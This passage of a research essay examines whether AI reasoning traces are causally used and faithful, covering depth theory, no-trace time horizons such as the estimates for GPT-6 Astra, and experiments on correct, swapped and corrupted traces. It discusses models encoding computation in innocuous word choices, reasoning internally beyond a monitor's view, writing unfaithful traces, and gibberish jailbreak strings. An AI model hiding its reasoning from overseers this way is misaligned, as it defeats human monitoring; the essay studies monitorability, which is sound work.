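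On other problems, merging doesn't seem to help. One example is deciding whether a final statement follows from a long list of rules such as "if A and B are true, then C is true", which is among the hardest problems in P. If a circuit of modest size could always solve it in a number of rounds that grew only slowly with the length of the list, the same would be true of every problem in P, which few complexity theorists expect. A model should run out of layers much sooner on problems like this. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) makes a similar comparison between layers and tokens. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises the result as showing that written steps let a model with a fixed number of layers solve serial problems that would otherwise require "proportionally many layers".

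A model without enough depth to solve the problem can still guess, and with five cups it will be right one time in five. So the argument applies only to models that answer such problems reliably. For those models, it shows that the written steps are causally important, and we don't need to read the trace to know this.

### The words can be a code

The theorems above establish only that information passes through the tokens, and they all still hold if the vocabulary is shuffled. In the cup game, the trace "3, 2, 2, 1" works because the model can read each entry back and look up the next swap. If the numbers 1 to 5 were replaced throughout with "well", "so", "hmm", "wait" and "right", the trace would become "hmm, so, so, well", and a model trained on this code could follow the ball just as well.

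A token from a vocabulary of 200,000 can carry about 17 bits of information, while the position of the ball takes less than 3. In principle, a model could use the spare capacity to encode part of a calculation in its choice between two words that mean the same thing.

The trace doesn't have to contain every intermediate result. If layer 40 computes a result at one position, layer 41 can use it at any later position without it being written out. Only results that have to go back to a lower layer need to pass through a token.

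Feng and colleagues draw a more hopeful lesson from their result. Their model's steps are in ordinary mathematical notation, which they take as support for the idea that language models can "convey meaningful human thoughts". Their proof shows that readable steps are sufficient, so a model loses nothing essential by writing them. Whether a model will use readable steps rather than some other code is a separate question, but Korbak's group gave the reason to expect it, which is that models learned to write from human text.

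Tokens can help even when they carry no information. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman showed this in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) with small Transformers (34 million parameters). In their main task, the model received a list of up to 12 multi-digit entries and had to say whether any three of them summed to a multiple of 10 in every digit position. A list of 12 entries contains 220 possible groups of three. Models that answered immediately failed on the longer lists, even with five times as much training, while models that first produced a row of dots reached 100% accuracy. On a second task, involving pairs, the models that produced dots reached 94%.

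The dots were identical, so they couldn't carry a result back to the model's first layer. They gave the model more positions at which to check different groups in parallel. This helps when a problem splits into many small independent parts, as this one does, but not when it requires a long chain of dependent steps. A Transformer given a row of dots is still limited to problems in TC⁰.

The models also couldn't learn to use the dots from training on dots alone. The researchers had to mix in examples with written steps that broke the problem into independent parts. Language models of the time gained little from filler on ordinary questions, but Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, refers to an earlier finding that recent models do better at mathematics without a reasoning trace if the prompt includes filler tokens or repeats the problem.

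### How much models now solve with no trace

Theory can't locate the limit for a real model, so researchers measure it. They tell the model to answer immediately, which tests what it can do without a trace, and compare its successes with how long people need for the same problems. They usually summarize the results as a "time horizon", which is how long people take on problems that the model solves about half of.

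In December 2025, Greenblatt estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes on mathematics without written steps, and found that such horizons had been doubling every nine months. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff et al.) found a doubling time of roughly a year.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is far above both trends. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested it before release and estimated a horizon of about 30 minutes on mathematics. Nine months of growth at Greenblatt's rate would have taken Opus 4.5's 3.5 minutes to about 7. *astra is hard to monitor* quotes AISI's warning, from OpenAI's safety report on the model (the system card), that contamination may have inflated the figure. Astra's training data may have included the test problems or very similar ones, in which case the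 model could partly have remembered the answers. AISI also had limited time to test the model.

Later estimates are similar. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the model on a broader set of tasks and estimated that its horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes, but could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly all the tasks. The same researchers had earlier forecast, from data up to April 2026, that horizons might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

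In December 2026, AISI published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). According to a Chinese news account of its results, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without written working. The best model AISI had tested before Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

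Contamination probably doesn't explain the whole jump. On the broader set of tasks, Astra clearly improved on those that need several steps in sequence, such as following a chain of look-ups in which each entry points to the next. A model can't easily answer these from memory. Still, minutes of human time are a poor measure of sequential depth. A competition problem might take a student half an hour because the right idea is hard to find, even if the solution then needs only a few steps. A model that recognises the idea at once could solve that problem in one pass and still lose track of the ball after a few dozen swaps.

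### Why no-trace capability is rising

One cause seems to be better prediction of text. Developers measure how well a base model, the text predictor that they start from, does this by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p(token | all tokens before it))

A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. An OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), found that lower base-model perplexity improves reasoning without a trace, as do some changes to a model's architecture. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post by draganover (2026), collects further evidence and reports a strong correlation between the perplexity of base models and how capable the finished models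 built from them are without a trace.

A plausible reason is that human writing leaves out most of the working. A textbook may go from an equation to its solution in one line, so a model that predicts the next line well has to do the missing steps internally. The correlation alone doesn't prove this, because models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger, and extra layers would by themselves improve a model's ability to solve problems without a trace.

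Recurrent depth is the architectural change that has attracted the most attention. A model with recurrent depth runs some of its layers several times before it produces each token, so a result from a higher layer can return to a lower one without becoming text. These intermediate results stay in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, and don't appear in the trace.

The argument for written steps assumes that a model performs a fixed and fairly small number of sequential operations per token. Looped Transformers avoid this limit by running the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that they can carry out any deterministic computation that a trace makes possible, using as many iterations as the trace has steps. A loop that ran a thousand times could follow a thousand swaps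 without writing them down.

draganover notes that Astra is reportedly a looped Transformer, though apparently only to a small degree. *astra is hard to monitor* reports that OpenAI attributes the change mainly to Astra's greater general capability and considers the effect of recurrent depth small. The account doubts that this is the full explanation, because it expected general progress to bring the model to between 5 and 9 minutes.

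### Fewer problems that force the use of a trace

Suppose a model writes a long trace while solving a problem that would take a person ten minutes. For Opus 4.5, with its horizon of 3.5 minutes, this was fair evidence that the trace helped produce the answer. For Astra it is weak evidence, because Astra can often solve such problems without a trace. Astra may still use the trace when it writes one, but only a test such as cutting the trace short could show whether it does. As models get better at solving problems without a trace, fewer problems are hard enough to suggest that the trace helped.

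Even a model that needs a trace can write down fewer steps if it can do more of them in a single pass. A model that can follow 10 swaps in a single pass needs to write down the ball's position only once every 10 swaps, or about 100 times for 1,000 swaps. If a later model can follow 100 swaps in a single pass, it needs only 10 entries, and a reader who wants to know what happened between entries has to work out 100 swaps at a time.

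## Experiments that train models on correct and incorrect traces

On some problems a model has to pass information through its trace, but the theory doesn't require the words that carry it to be true. Researchers can test whether truth matters by training one model on correct traces and another on traces with errors, keeping the questions and answers the same, and comparing how well the two models solve new problems. If traces help because their steps are correct, the model trained on errors should do much worse.

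### Checking a search line by line

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to find a path through a 30 by 30 grid of free cells and walls. The models had about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of 944 tokens made for the task. They started from random parameters and were trained only on 500,000 examples, each containing a maze, the record of a search through it, and the resulting path.

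The search method was A*, a standard way to find shortest routes. It keeps an "open" list of cells that it could visit next and a "closed" list of cells that it has visited. For each cell on the open list it computes

f = g + h

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. It visits the cell with the lowest f, moves it to the closed list, adds the free neighbours to the open list, and repeats this until it visits the goal. In the traces, "create 2 1 c1 c1" puts the cell at column 2, row 1 on the open list, with g = 1 and h = 1, and "close 2 1 c1 c1" records the visit.

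Every line of a trace is an instruction, so a checking program can carry out the trace from the top, keeping its own two lists. It rejects the trace at the first malformed line, or if the model adds a wall, adds a cell that isn't next to the last one visited, visits a cell that isn't on the open list, or visits a cell twice. The trace must also reach the goal, and the path in the answer must match the one the search found. Neither the search nor the path has to be the shortest possible.

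The main training set used mazes generated by Wilson's algorithm, which have no loops. A model trained on the paths alone solved 10.0% of new mazes of this kind. A model trained with correct traces solved 79.9%, and 97.7% of its successful responses had valid traces. Valmeekam and colleagues stress that this is below the 100% they would expect if the trace were the source of the answer. That standard seems harsh, because these traces run to hundreds of lines and one wrong line makes the whole trace invalid.

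Their test on harder mazes is more informative. They trained another model on 50,000 mazes whose A* traces were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long. It solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range, and 87.9% of those successes had valid traces. On mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it solved 16.2%, and 51.8% of the successes had valid traces. Longer traces offer more chances for an error, but if the error rate per line had stayed the same, validity would have fallen only to about 78%. So the model made more mistakes per line when traces were longer than those it was trained on, but sometimes still found the path.

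### Another maze's trace

Valmeekam and colleagues then shuffled the traces among the training examples, so that each maze kept its correct path but came with the trace of a search through a different maze. They did this for the Wilson mazes and for "caves", grids in which 30% to 50% of the cells, chosen at random, are walls. The table gives the share of new mazes that each model solved. Its depth-first mazes have long corridors, and its Drunkard's Walk caves are dug out of solid wall by a random walk.

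| Training mazes | Training traces | Wilson | Depth-first | Drunkard's Walk | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Wilson | Correct | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Caves | Correct | 40.8% | 19.9% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| Caves | Swapped | 45.8% | 29.0% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, but they matched the models trained on correct traces on Wilson mazes and beat them by 33 points on caves. The advantage on caves also appeared in a second pair of models started from different random parameters, where the model trained on correct traces solved 64.9% and the one trained on swapped traces solved 86.8%.

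In a smaller experiment with 50,000 Wilson mazes, accuracy dropped when the training set mixed correct and swapped traces, and recovered when all the traces were swapped. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that traces help because they follow a consistent pattern, whether or not their steps are correct.

### Rewarding the answer afterwards

The researchers next used GRPO to train each of the four trace-writing models on 10,000 more mazes, rewarding only the answer. The Wilson model with swapped traces improved from 83.3% to 99.5% without ever writing a valid trace. As the selection argument predicts, the reward did not correct traces that weren't preventing correct answers.

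Among the models that had learned from correct traces, the Wilson model's accuracy rose to 89.6%, and its traces stayed about 98% valid. The cave model's accuracy also rose, from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Out of every 100 caves, the number it solved with a valid trace fell from about 46 to 39, while the number it solved with an invalid trace rose from about 11 to 50, so flawed positives accounted for the whole improvement.

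Its most common error also changed. Across all five test sets, the share of traces that failed because the model visited a cell it had never put on the open list rose from 18% to 40%. A model that omits some "create" lines would fail this way even if its search were otherwise sensible. Because the checker only passes or fails whole traces, it can't distinguish such a trace from nonsense.

A wrong step may also matter less in a cave than in a maze. A Wilson maze has only one route to the goal, while a cave often has several, and any legal path counts as correct. In Barzilai's terms, a wrong step in a cave is more likely to still lead to an accepted answer, so training does less to discourage it. Nobody has tested this explanation.

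### What a swapped trace could be doing

The swap removes any connection between trace and maze from the training data. A model that fitted this data perfectly would write a trace without regard to the maze, then find the path from the maze without regard to the trace. The error records are consistent with the first of these behaviors, since nearly all the swapped traces began somewhere other than the start or ran into a wall, as a search through a different maze would. The swap isn't a direct test of causal importance, because it doesn't change the trace that a trained model has in its context when it answers.

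A trace like that can't contain the results of the search, so something else must explain the increase from 10.0% to 83.3%. The trace might give the model room for extra parallel computation, as the rows of dots did for Pfau's models.

Extra length doesn't seem to be enough by itself, though. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) describes models trained on traces for a similar shortest-path task. Padding the traces without changing the search strategy made the models slightly worse, but they were biased towards long, repetitive and systematic traces. This supports the second candidate, a regular format, which is also how Valmeekam and colleagues interpret the dip with mixed data. It is still more a description than a mechanism, because it doesn't specify what the model does with the regularity.

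The third possibility is that the trace does nothing at answer time and helped only during training. A swapped trace describes the wrong maze, but it still shows which cells are neighbours and how to measure distance. A model that starts from random parameters gets far more practice from it than from a path alone. *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025) reports an effect of this kind, in which models kept their performance when the researchers removed the reasoning tokens after training. Researchers could test this possibility by making the swapped-trace model answer without a trace. If it still solved about 83% of mazes, the trace would not be contributing to its answers.

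The study's appendix gives some support to the third explanation. Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, a model already trained on a huge amount of text, and wrote the A* traces as English sentences.

| Fine-tuned on | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's Walk | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.7% | 98.5% | 78.2% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
| Correct traces | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 53.4% | 6.0% |
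| Swapped traces | 98.0% | 98.2% | 76.6% | 38.1% | 0.7% |

Kruskal mazes are another kind without loops. The researchers describe these results as largely consistent with the earlier ones, because the swapped-trace model did far better than the untrained one, which solved 1.3% of Wilson mazes. But the model trained on answers alone did too. Compared with that model, training on swapped traces added essentially nothing, while training on correct traces added 21 points on depth-first mazes. The researchers point out that the model may have seen mazes in its earlier training. If so, it no longer needed the practice that swapped traces provide, and it could learn something new only from correct traces.

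*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced traces at answer time rather than during training. The language models had been trained with answer-only reward. For each question, the researchers replaced the model's trace with traces of similar length that it had written for other questions, then measured the probability of the original answer. On average, that probability fell in every model. The content of the traces therefore mattered, although some of the drop may have come from the replacement traces misleading the models, not just failing to help them.

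### School mathematics, where the swap fails

The most serious limit on the maze result comes from *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), which shares a co-author, Kambhampati, with the maze study. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems about quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of organs in all the manatees of a salt marsh. A correct trace computes one quantity per line, and a program can check that each line uses the right inputs. The training problems had up to 15 operations. All arithmetic uses remainders after division by 23, and a model that always answers 0 gets about 15% of problems right.

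| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| First 30% of lines scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |

In this experiment, the model trained on swapped traces did slightly worse than the model trained without traces. The 81.7% is high only because most of the test problems were short. On problems with up to four operations, both models were almost always right. On problems with eleven operations, the swapped-trace model was right 30% of the time, compared with 100% for the model trained on correct traces.

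Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the harder problems require more sequential steps, while the unfamiliar mazes only rearrange a grid of the same size. This explanation fits the theory of written steps, because another problem's trace doesn't contain the intermediate results that the model needs.

The scrambled traces show that an invalid trace can still be useful. The researchers shuffled the tokens in the first part of each trace and left the remaining lines intact. No trace from the resulting model passed the checker, yet on problems with 15 operations it got three times as many answers right as the model with no trace. The readable lines evidently helped, and the jumbled names and numbers may have helped too.

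Even for the model trained only on correct traces, the share of correct answers with invalid traces rose on harder problems, from 0.5% at 15 operations to 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. There were 750 such cases at 23 operations. In 352 of them, the checker couldn't parse the trace. In 234, the model used the wrong quantity, but it had the same value as the right one. In 119, the model got a wrong value that it later multiplied by zero. In only 20, a wrong value affected the final answer, which happened to be correct anyway. So it is clear how the model still got the right answer in just under half of the cases, but not in those where the trace couldn't be parsed.

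The training traces also contained no unnecessary steps, and the model's own traces almost never did. Earlier researchers had taken this as evidence of planning, but it depended on the training traces. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that computed everything in the problem, only 40% of its own traces on problems with 15 operations were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% before.

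### Wrong facts and scrambled digits

Most developers start from a pretrained model, as the Qwen3-8B test did. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, fine-tuned such models to answer questions about a passage. A correct trace named the type of question and quoted the relevant fact. An incorrect trace named the wrong type and quoted the wrong fact, but was still followed by the correct answer. The questions came from CoTemp, which asks about events that overlap in time; MARCO, which consists of real search queries; and bAbI, which consists of simple stories.

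| Dataset | Model | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| CoTemp | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

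Bhambri and colleagues conclude that correct traces don't necessarily improve answers. Their table supports that conclusion but little more. Incorrect traces beat correct ones in three of the seven rows and lost in four, including the one with the largest model. Training on answers alone beat correct traces in five. Looking up a fact in a passage takes few sequential steps, so these models mostly didn't need a trace, and a wrong one could do only limited damage. The traces that models wrote after training on incorrect ones were also less wrong than the training traces. By the paper's measure, the two smaller models trained on wrong facts still quoted the right fact 57% and 74% of the time on CoTemp.

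A study of competition mathematics is harder to dismiss on those grounds. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) damaged 4,618 correct solutions by a reasoning model in various ways, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them. The model averaged 54.2% across four problem sets before fine-tuning and 66.3% after fine-tuning on intact solutions.

| Damage to the training traces | Average score |
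|---|---|
| Solutions with wrong final answers instead of correct ones | 63.1% |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0% |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced by inserted ones | 44.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a training trace matters more than its content. A model can learn from traces in which most of the numbers are wrong, but it gains little from traces whose steps are in the wrong order.

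The results for digits have a simpler explanation than that content doesn't matter. When 70% of digits are random, the correct digit still appears 37% of the time, because a random digit is correct one time in ten. Each of the nine wrong digits appears only 7% of the time, so the correct digit is still by far the best guess. The model could already do arithmetic, so it could learn the style of a long solution from the damaged examples and use correct numbers when writing its own. When every digit is random, no digit is a better guess than any other, and the score falls to 2.7%.

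"Structure" is also a loose term for something close to validity. A proof with its steps shuffled is no longer a proof, so the damage from shuffling is evidence that the logical order of a trace matters. The smaller differences also call for caution, because one of the four sets, AIME 2024, has just 30 problems, and a single problem moves its score by 3.3 points.

### How much noise a model tolerates

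None of these studies directly measures whether the trained model uses its own trace. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, built an experiment that does. Their very small Transformers learned lines such as

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

with all arithmetic done in remainders after division by 97, so that −1 becomes 96. The middle expression serves as a one-step trace. In a fraction ε₁ of the training examples, the researchers replaced one of the numbers in the question with a random one, and in a fraction ε₂ they did the same to the 18 in the trace. The final answer always stayed correct for the original numbers.

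With clean data, a model could get every answer right by using the question, the trace, or both. To find out which it used, the researchers changed the 18 at answer time and checked whether the 96 changed with it.

Models trained on clean data computed the answer from the trace, and so did models trained with a little noise. Above a threshold of trace noise, models calculated the answer directly from the question, whatever the trace contained. The threshold depends on how noisy the question is. With 10% noise in the question and 1% in the trace, the model relied on the trace throughout training. With those noise levels swapped, it relied on the trace at first and ignored it by the end. In between, it compared the question with the trace, and when they disagreed it spread its probability over all 97 possible answers.

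A model should prefer whichever source predicts the answer better, but these models kept using the trace even when it was slightly noisier than the question. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a preference for simple rules, since getting the answer takes one operation from the trace and two from the question. When they made the question require three operations, models tolerated even more noise in the trace before switching to the question.

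This suggests an explanation for the maze results. When all the traces are swapped, they are pure noise, so a model should learn to ignore their contents and use the maze. When only some are swapped, a model can neither rely on the traces nor ignore them, and the stage of spread bets suggests why accuracy might dip. The analogy is loose, because the maze traces are hundreds of times longer and nobody has run the same test on them.

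In a blog post about the work, Zhong hypothesizes that clean traces may turn models that match patterns into models that reason causally, and adds that this remains untested outside this toy task. The experiments also used ordinary next-token training, so they don't show whether rewarding only the answer makes a model rely more or less on its trace.

### Length and difficulty

People often take a long trace as a sign that a problem is hard for the model, but the Wilson model's trace lengths tracked difficulty only on new Wilson mazes, not on caves. Difficulty here is the length of the true A* record, which measures how much searching a maze requires. The rank correlation between trace length and record length was 0.98 on new Wilson mazes (1 would be a perfect match) and 0.02 on caves.

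The researchers also gave the model 100 grids with start and goal in open space. A* would barely have to search on these, but the model solved only 5 and often kept writing until it reached the 32,000-token limit. Kambhampati's group infers that trace length reflects a problem's unfamiliarity more than its difficulty. That seems right for this model. It had learned to imitate records of the correct length for one kind of maze, so there was no reason to expect sensible lengths elsewhere. A model that learned its traces through answer-only training on many kinds of problem could behave differently.

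### Traces as learned additions to the prompt

If a trace can help without being true, it needs some other description. Kambhampati and colleagues propose the one mentioned earlier, an addition to the prompt that the model learns to supply for itself. More exactly, training would teach the model a function

PA = f(T, LLM)

that takes a task T and the language model itself and returns text that raises the chance of a correct answer. They suspect that such text works by making an unfamiliar problem look more like the training data. For evidence that it needn't be readable, they point to jailbreaks, in which a string of gibberish added to a prompt gets a model to ignore its safety training.

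Some newer evidence supports this view. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that "Okay" opens 83% of the artificial reasoning traces in part of the training data for Olmo-3-7B, an openly released model. By editing that data and retraining, the researchers could change which opening words led the model to reason well, and a new phrase that described no method worked about as well. The word helps because of the text it appeared with in training. However, this result concerns how a trace begins, and the cue works by setting off the reasoning that follows. *State over Tokens* (2025) makes a related distinction between reasoning tokens, which only have to serve the final answer, and the English that a person reads in them.

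Korbak's group would object that on hard problems the trace serves as working memory, so its content can't be arbitrary. Models trained on swapped traces perform far worse on long word problems, which supports this objection. Puduppully and colleagues accept that their result fits this view, but reply that a trace can be necessary and still contain the wrong derivation.

The proposal rules out too little. A flawless proof and a lucky string of gibberish both count as additions to the prompt if they raise the chance of a correct answer. To make predictions, the proposal needs some account of which additions work. On word problems with 15 operations, models trained to write about a different problem got 19.9% right, while models trained to write about the actual problem got 98.8%. Nearly all the value of what these models learned to add depended on its being about the problem they were solving.

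## Whether training on answers makes traces used and correct

The models in the maze and word-problem experiments learned from traces that researchers gave them, but reasoning models do much of their learning from traces they generate themselves, with a reward for the answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* argues that this training "effectively searches for" the traces most useful for reaching a high-reward answer, so the trace will contain thinking that helps the model reach one. But a model can also learn to answer correctly whatever its trace contains, and a useful step can be wrong, as earlier sections explained. Several groups have measured how often each of these happens in pretrained language models.

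### Two scores for a trace

Yu and colleagues give each trace two scores. To compute the first, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), they cut the trace after each token, make the model answer at once, and record the probability that it gives the same answer as before. If p_k is that probability after k tokens and p_T is the probability after the full trace of T tokens, then

CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

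where the sum runs over every cut from k = 1 to T. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities p and q are by comparing each with their average m:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m)

KL(p, m) = p ln(p/m) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − m))

Suppose the probability of the final answer is 0.25 after an early cut and 0.95 after the full trace. Then m is 0.60, the two KL terms are about 0.25 and 0.33, and the divergence is about 0.29 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The largest possible value is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the probability is 0.95 throughout the trace, the divergence is zero at every cut, and so is CIR.

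Because CIR is an average over the whole trace, it also depends on when the probability changes. A jump from 0.25 to 0.95 halfway through gives a score of about 0.15, while the same jump a tenth of the way through gives only 0.03. A low score can therefore mean either that the trace had no effect on the probability or that its first few lines produced the whole change.

The second score, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), measures how explicit the trace is. Yu and colleagues delete the answer wherever it appears word for word in the trace, then ask a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to reach an answer by following what remains. They do this once with the question shown and once without it.

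SR = 1 if the two answers match, and 0 if they don't

A reader can follow the trace "In 16/64, strike out both sixes, leaving 1 over 4" without seeing the question, so it would pass even though its step is invalid. "Cancel the shared digit" would fail because it doesn't give the fraction.

### Forty tasks

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small instruction-following model that wasn't yet a reasoning model, using GRPO with a reward based only on its answers. They trained it separately on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically generated problems in algebra, geometry, logic and data manipulation. Each run used 20,000 examples and allowed traces of up to 1,024 tokens.

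During training, CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Scores that started low tended to end low, especially SR. Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. SR fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller improvements.

The traces changed in different ways. On geometry problems, the model learned to write out slopes, line equations and the point where the lines meet. On a task that involves rotating, mirroring and cropping a grid of numbers, its accuracy improved while its traces shrank to a general plan with no intermediate grids. The most extreme case came from another model, Llama-3.2-3B, on a number puzzle called futoshiki. By the end of training, its trace consisted of the words "reasoning process here", copied from the part of the prompt that explains the format.

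To find out whether the traces were helping, Yu and colleagues trained a second set of models in the same way but made them answer immediately. On tasks where both scores ended below 0.15, the models with traces were on average 5.3 percentage points less accurate than those without. Where at least one score ended high, the models with traces were 18 points more accurate. This comparison is more convincing than the scores alone because it doesn't depend on how a model responds to a truncated trace. It also suggests that the scores were low because the models had learned to do those tasks without a trace.

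The study tested small models on mostly short puzzles, so it provides little evidence of how often a large reasoning model ignores its trace on a hard problem. Model size made some difference even within the study. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 ended with low scores on most tasks. SR generally rose for the 7-billion-parameter version, but CIR still ended near zero on some tasks. Difficulty seems to matter too. When the researchers trained on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51, and SR from 0.23 to 0.42.

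However, one of the traces they print from this last experiment shows that the two scores are poor measures of validity. The problem asks for the area between y = |x| and y = 3 − |x|. The region is a square whose diagonals are both 3 units long, so its area is 4.5. The trained model's trace describes a different region, a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), and computes ½ × 6 × 1.5 = 4.5. The trace is therefore a flawed positive, although it is clearer and more detailed, as Yu and colleagues say of the new traces.

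### Right answers with wrong steps

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind counted such cases before reasoning models existed, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K in two ways. In one, the model repeatedly sampled 96 solutions to each problem and trained on those with correct answers. In the other, it learned to imitate human-written solutions. Human raters then checked every step of 200 solutions with correct answers from each model.

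The two models got almost the same share of final answers wrong, 23.5% for the one trained on answers and 22.3% for the one trained on human solutions. But 19.8% of the first model's correct answers came with a wrong step, compared with 11.4% of the second's. The raters often disagreed, so these figures are rough. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if errors counted only when both raters found them, and 31.7% if one rater was enough.

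More recent studies mostly replace human raters with a language model, which makes larger samples possible. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Qwen3-32B to check correct responses to competition-style mathematics problems. In the three models they tested, before they did any training of their own, between 20% and 40% of the correct responses were flawed positives (right answers reached through faulty reasoning).

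They then looked at how the rate of flawed positives might change as a model learns. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with answer-only reward, accuracy rose steadily while flawed positives stayed at around 30% of correct responses. An indirect comparison had suggested that the rate would fall. For that comparison, they grouped problems by how often a model solved them, as a stand-in for stages of learning, and found that flawed positives were most common on problems the model rarely solved and much less common on problems it usually solved.

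Both results could be right. During training, a model's reasoning may improve on familiar problems while it starts to answer harder ones correctly despite poor reasoning. Training may also reinforce flawed solutions about as strongly as sound ones, as Ding and colleagues suggest. An analysis that followed the same problems throughout training could distinguish these explanations.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, sampled about 1,000 solutions from Qwen3-8B and had a language model judge each step. The model was in its non-thinking mode, in which it writes out a solution without a long trace first. In responses with correct answers, 350 of the 1,928 steps (18.2%) were wrong, and half of those responses (194 of 388) contained at least one wrong step. In responses with wrong answers, 49.9% of the steps were correct, and answer-only training would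 discourage all of them.

The rates from these studies aren't comparable, because they depend on the model, the problems and above all the judge. Ding and colleagues found that many language models are too critical as judges and flag trivial faults such as an unsimplified fraction. A strict judge could easily find twice the rate that a lenient one does.

High rates of flawed traces also don't show that answer-only reward causes the flaws. Puduppully and colleagues trained models on correct traces without any reward, and on the hardest problems these models still wrote invalid traces for many of the questions they got right. A better question is whether answer-only reward removes existing flaws. Ding's training run suggests that it doesn't, while Wen's group found that it does, but slowly.

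For leading models, the evidence is thin and already dated. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, tested four models from 2025 on 32 questions and reported these rates of correct answers with unsound reasoning:

| Model | Flawed positives | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 of 29 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 of 27 | 30% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 11 of 26 | 42% |
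| o4-mini | 12 of 25 | 48% |

The researchers chose these questions because a much smaller model had answered each correctly at least once, but never with sound reasoning, so the rates on ordinary questions are probably much lower. Because OpenAI withholds its models' raw traces, the figures for GPT-5 and o4-mini must describe the solutions those models showed to the user. There seems to be no comparable public audit of the leading models of 2026, and outsiders could hardly do one while companies keep the traces hidden.

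### Answers that arrive from nowhere

Mang and colleagues also looked at how flawed positives reach the right answer. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with answer-only reward, then had four annotators sort the flaws in its flawed solutions into six types. One is "numerical coincidence", such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64. Others include testing a few cases and declaring a general rule, assuming without proof that a triangle is equilateral, and dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero.

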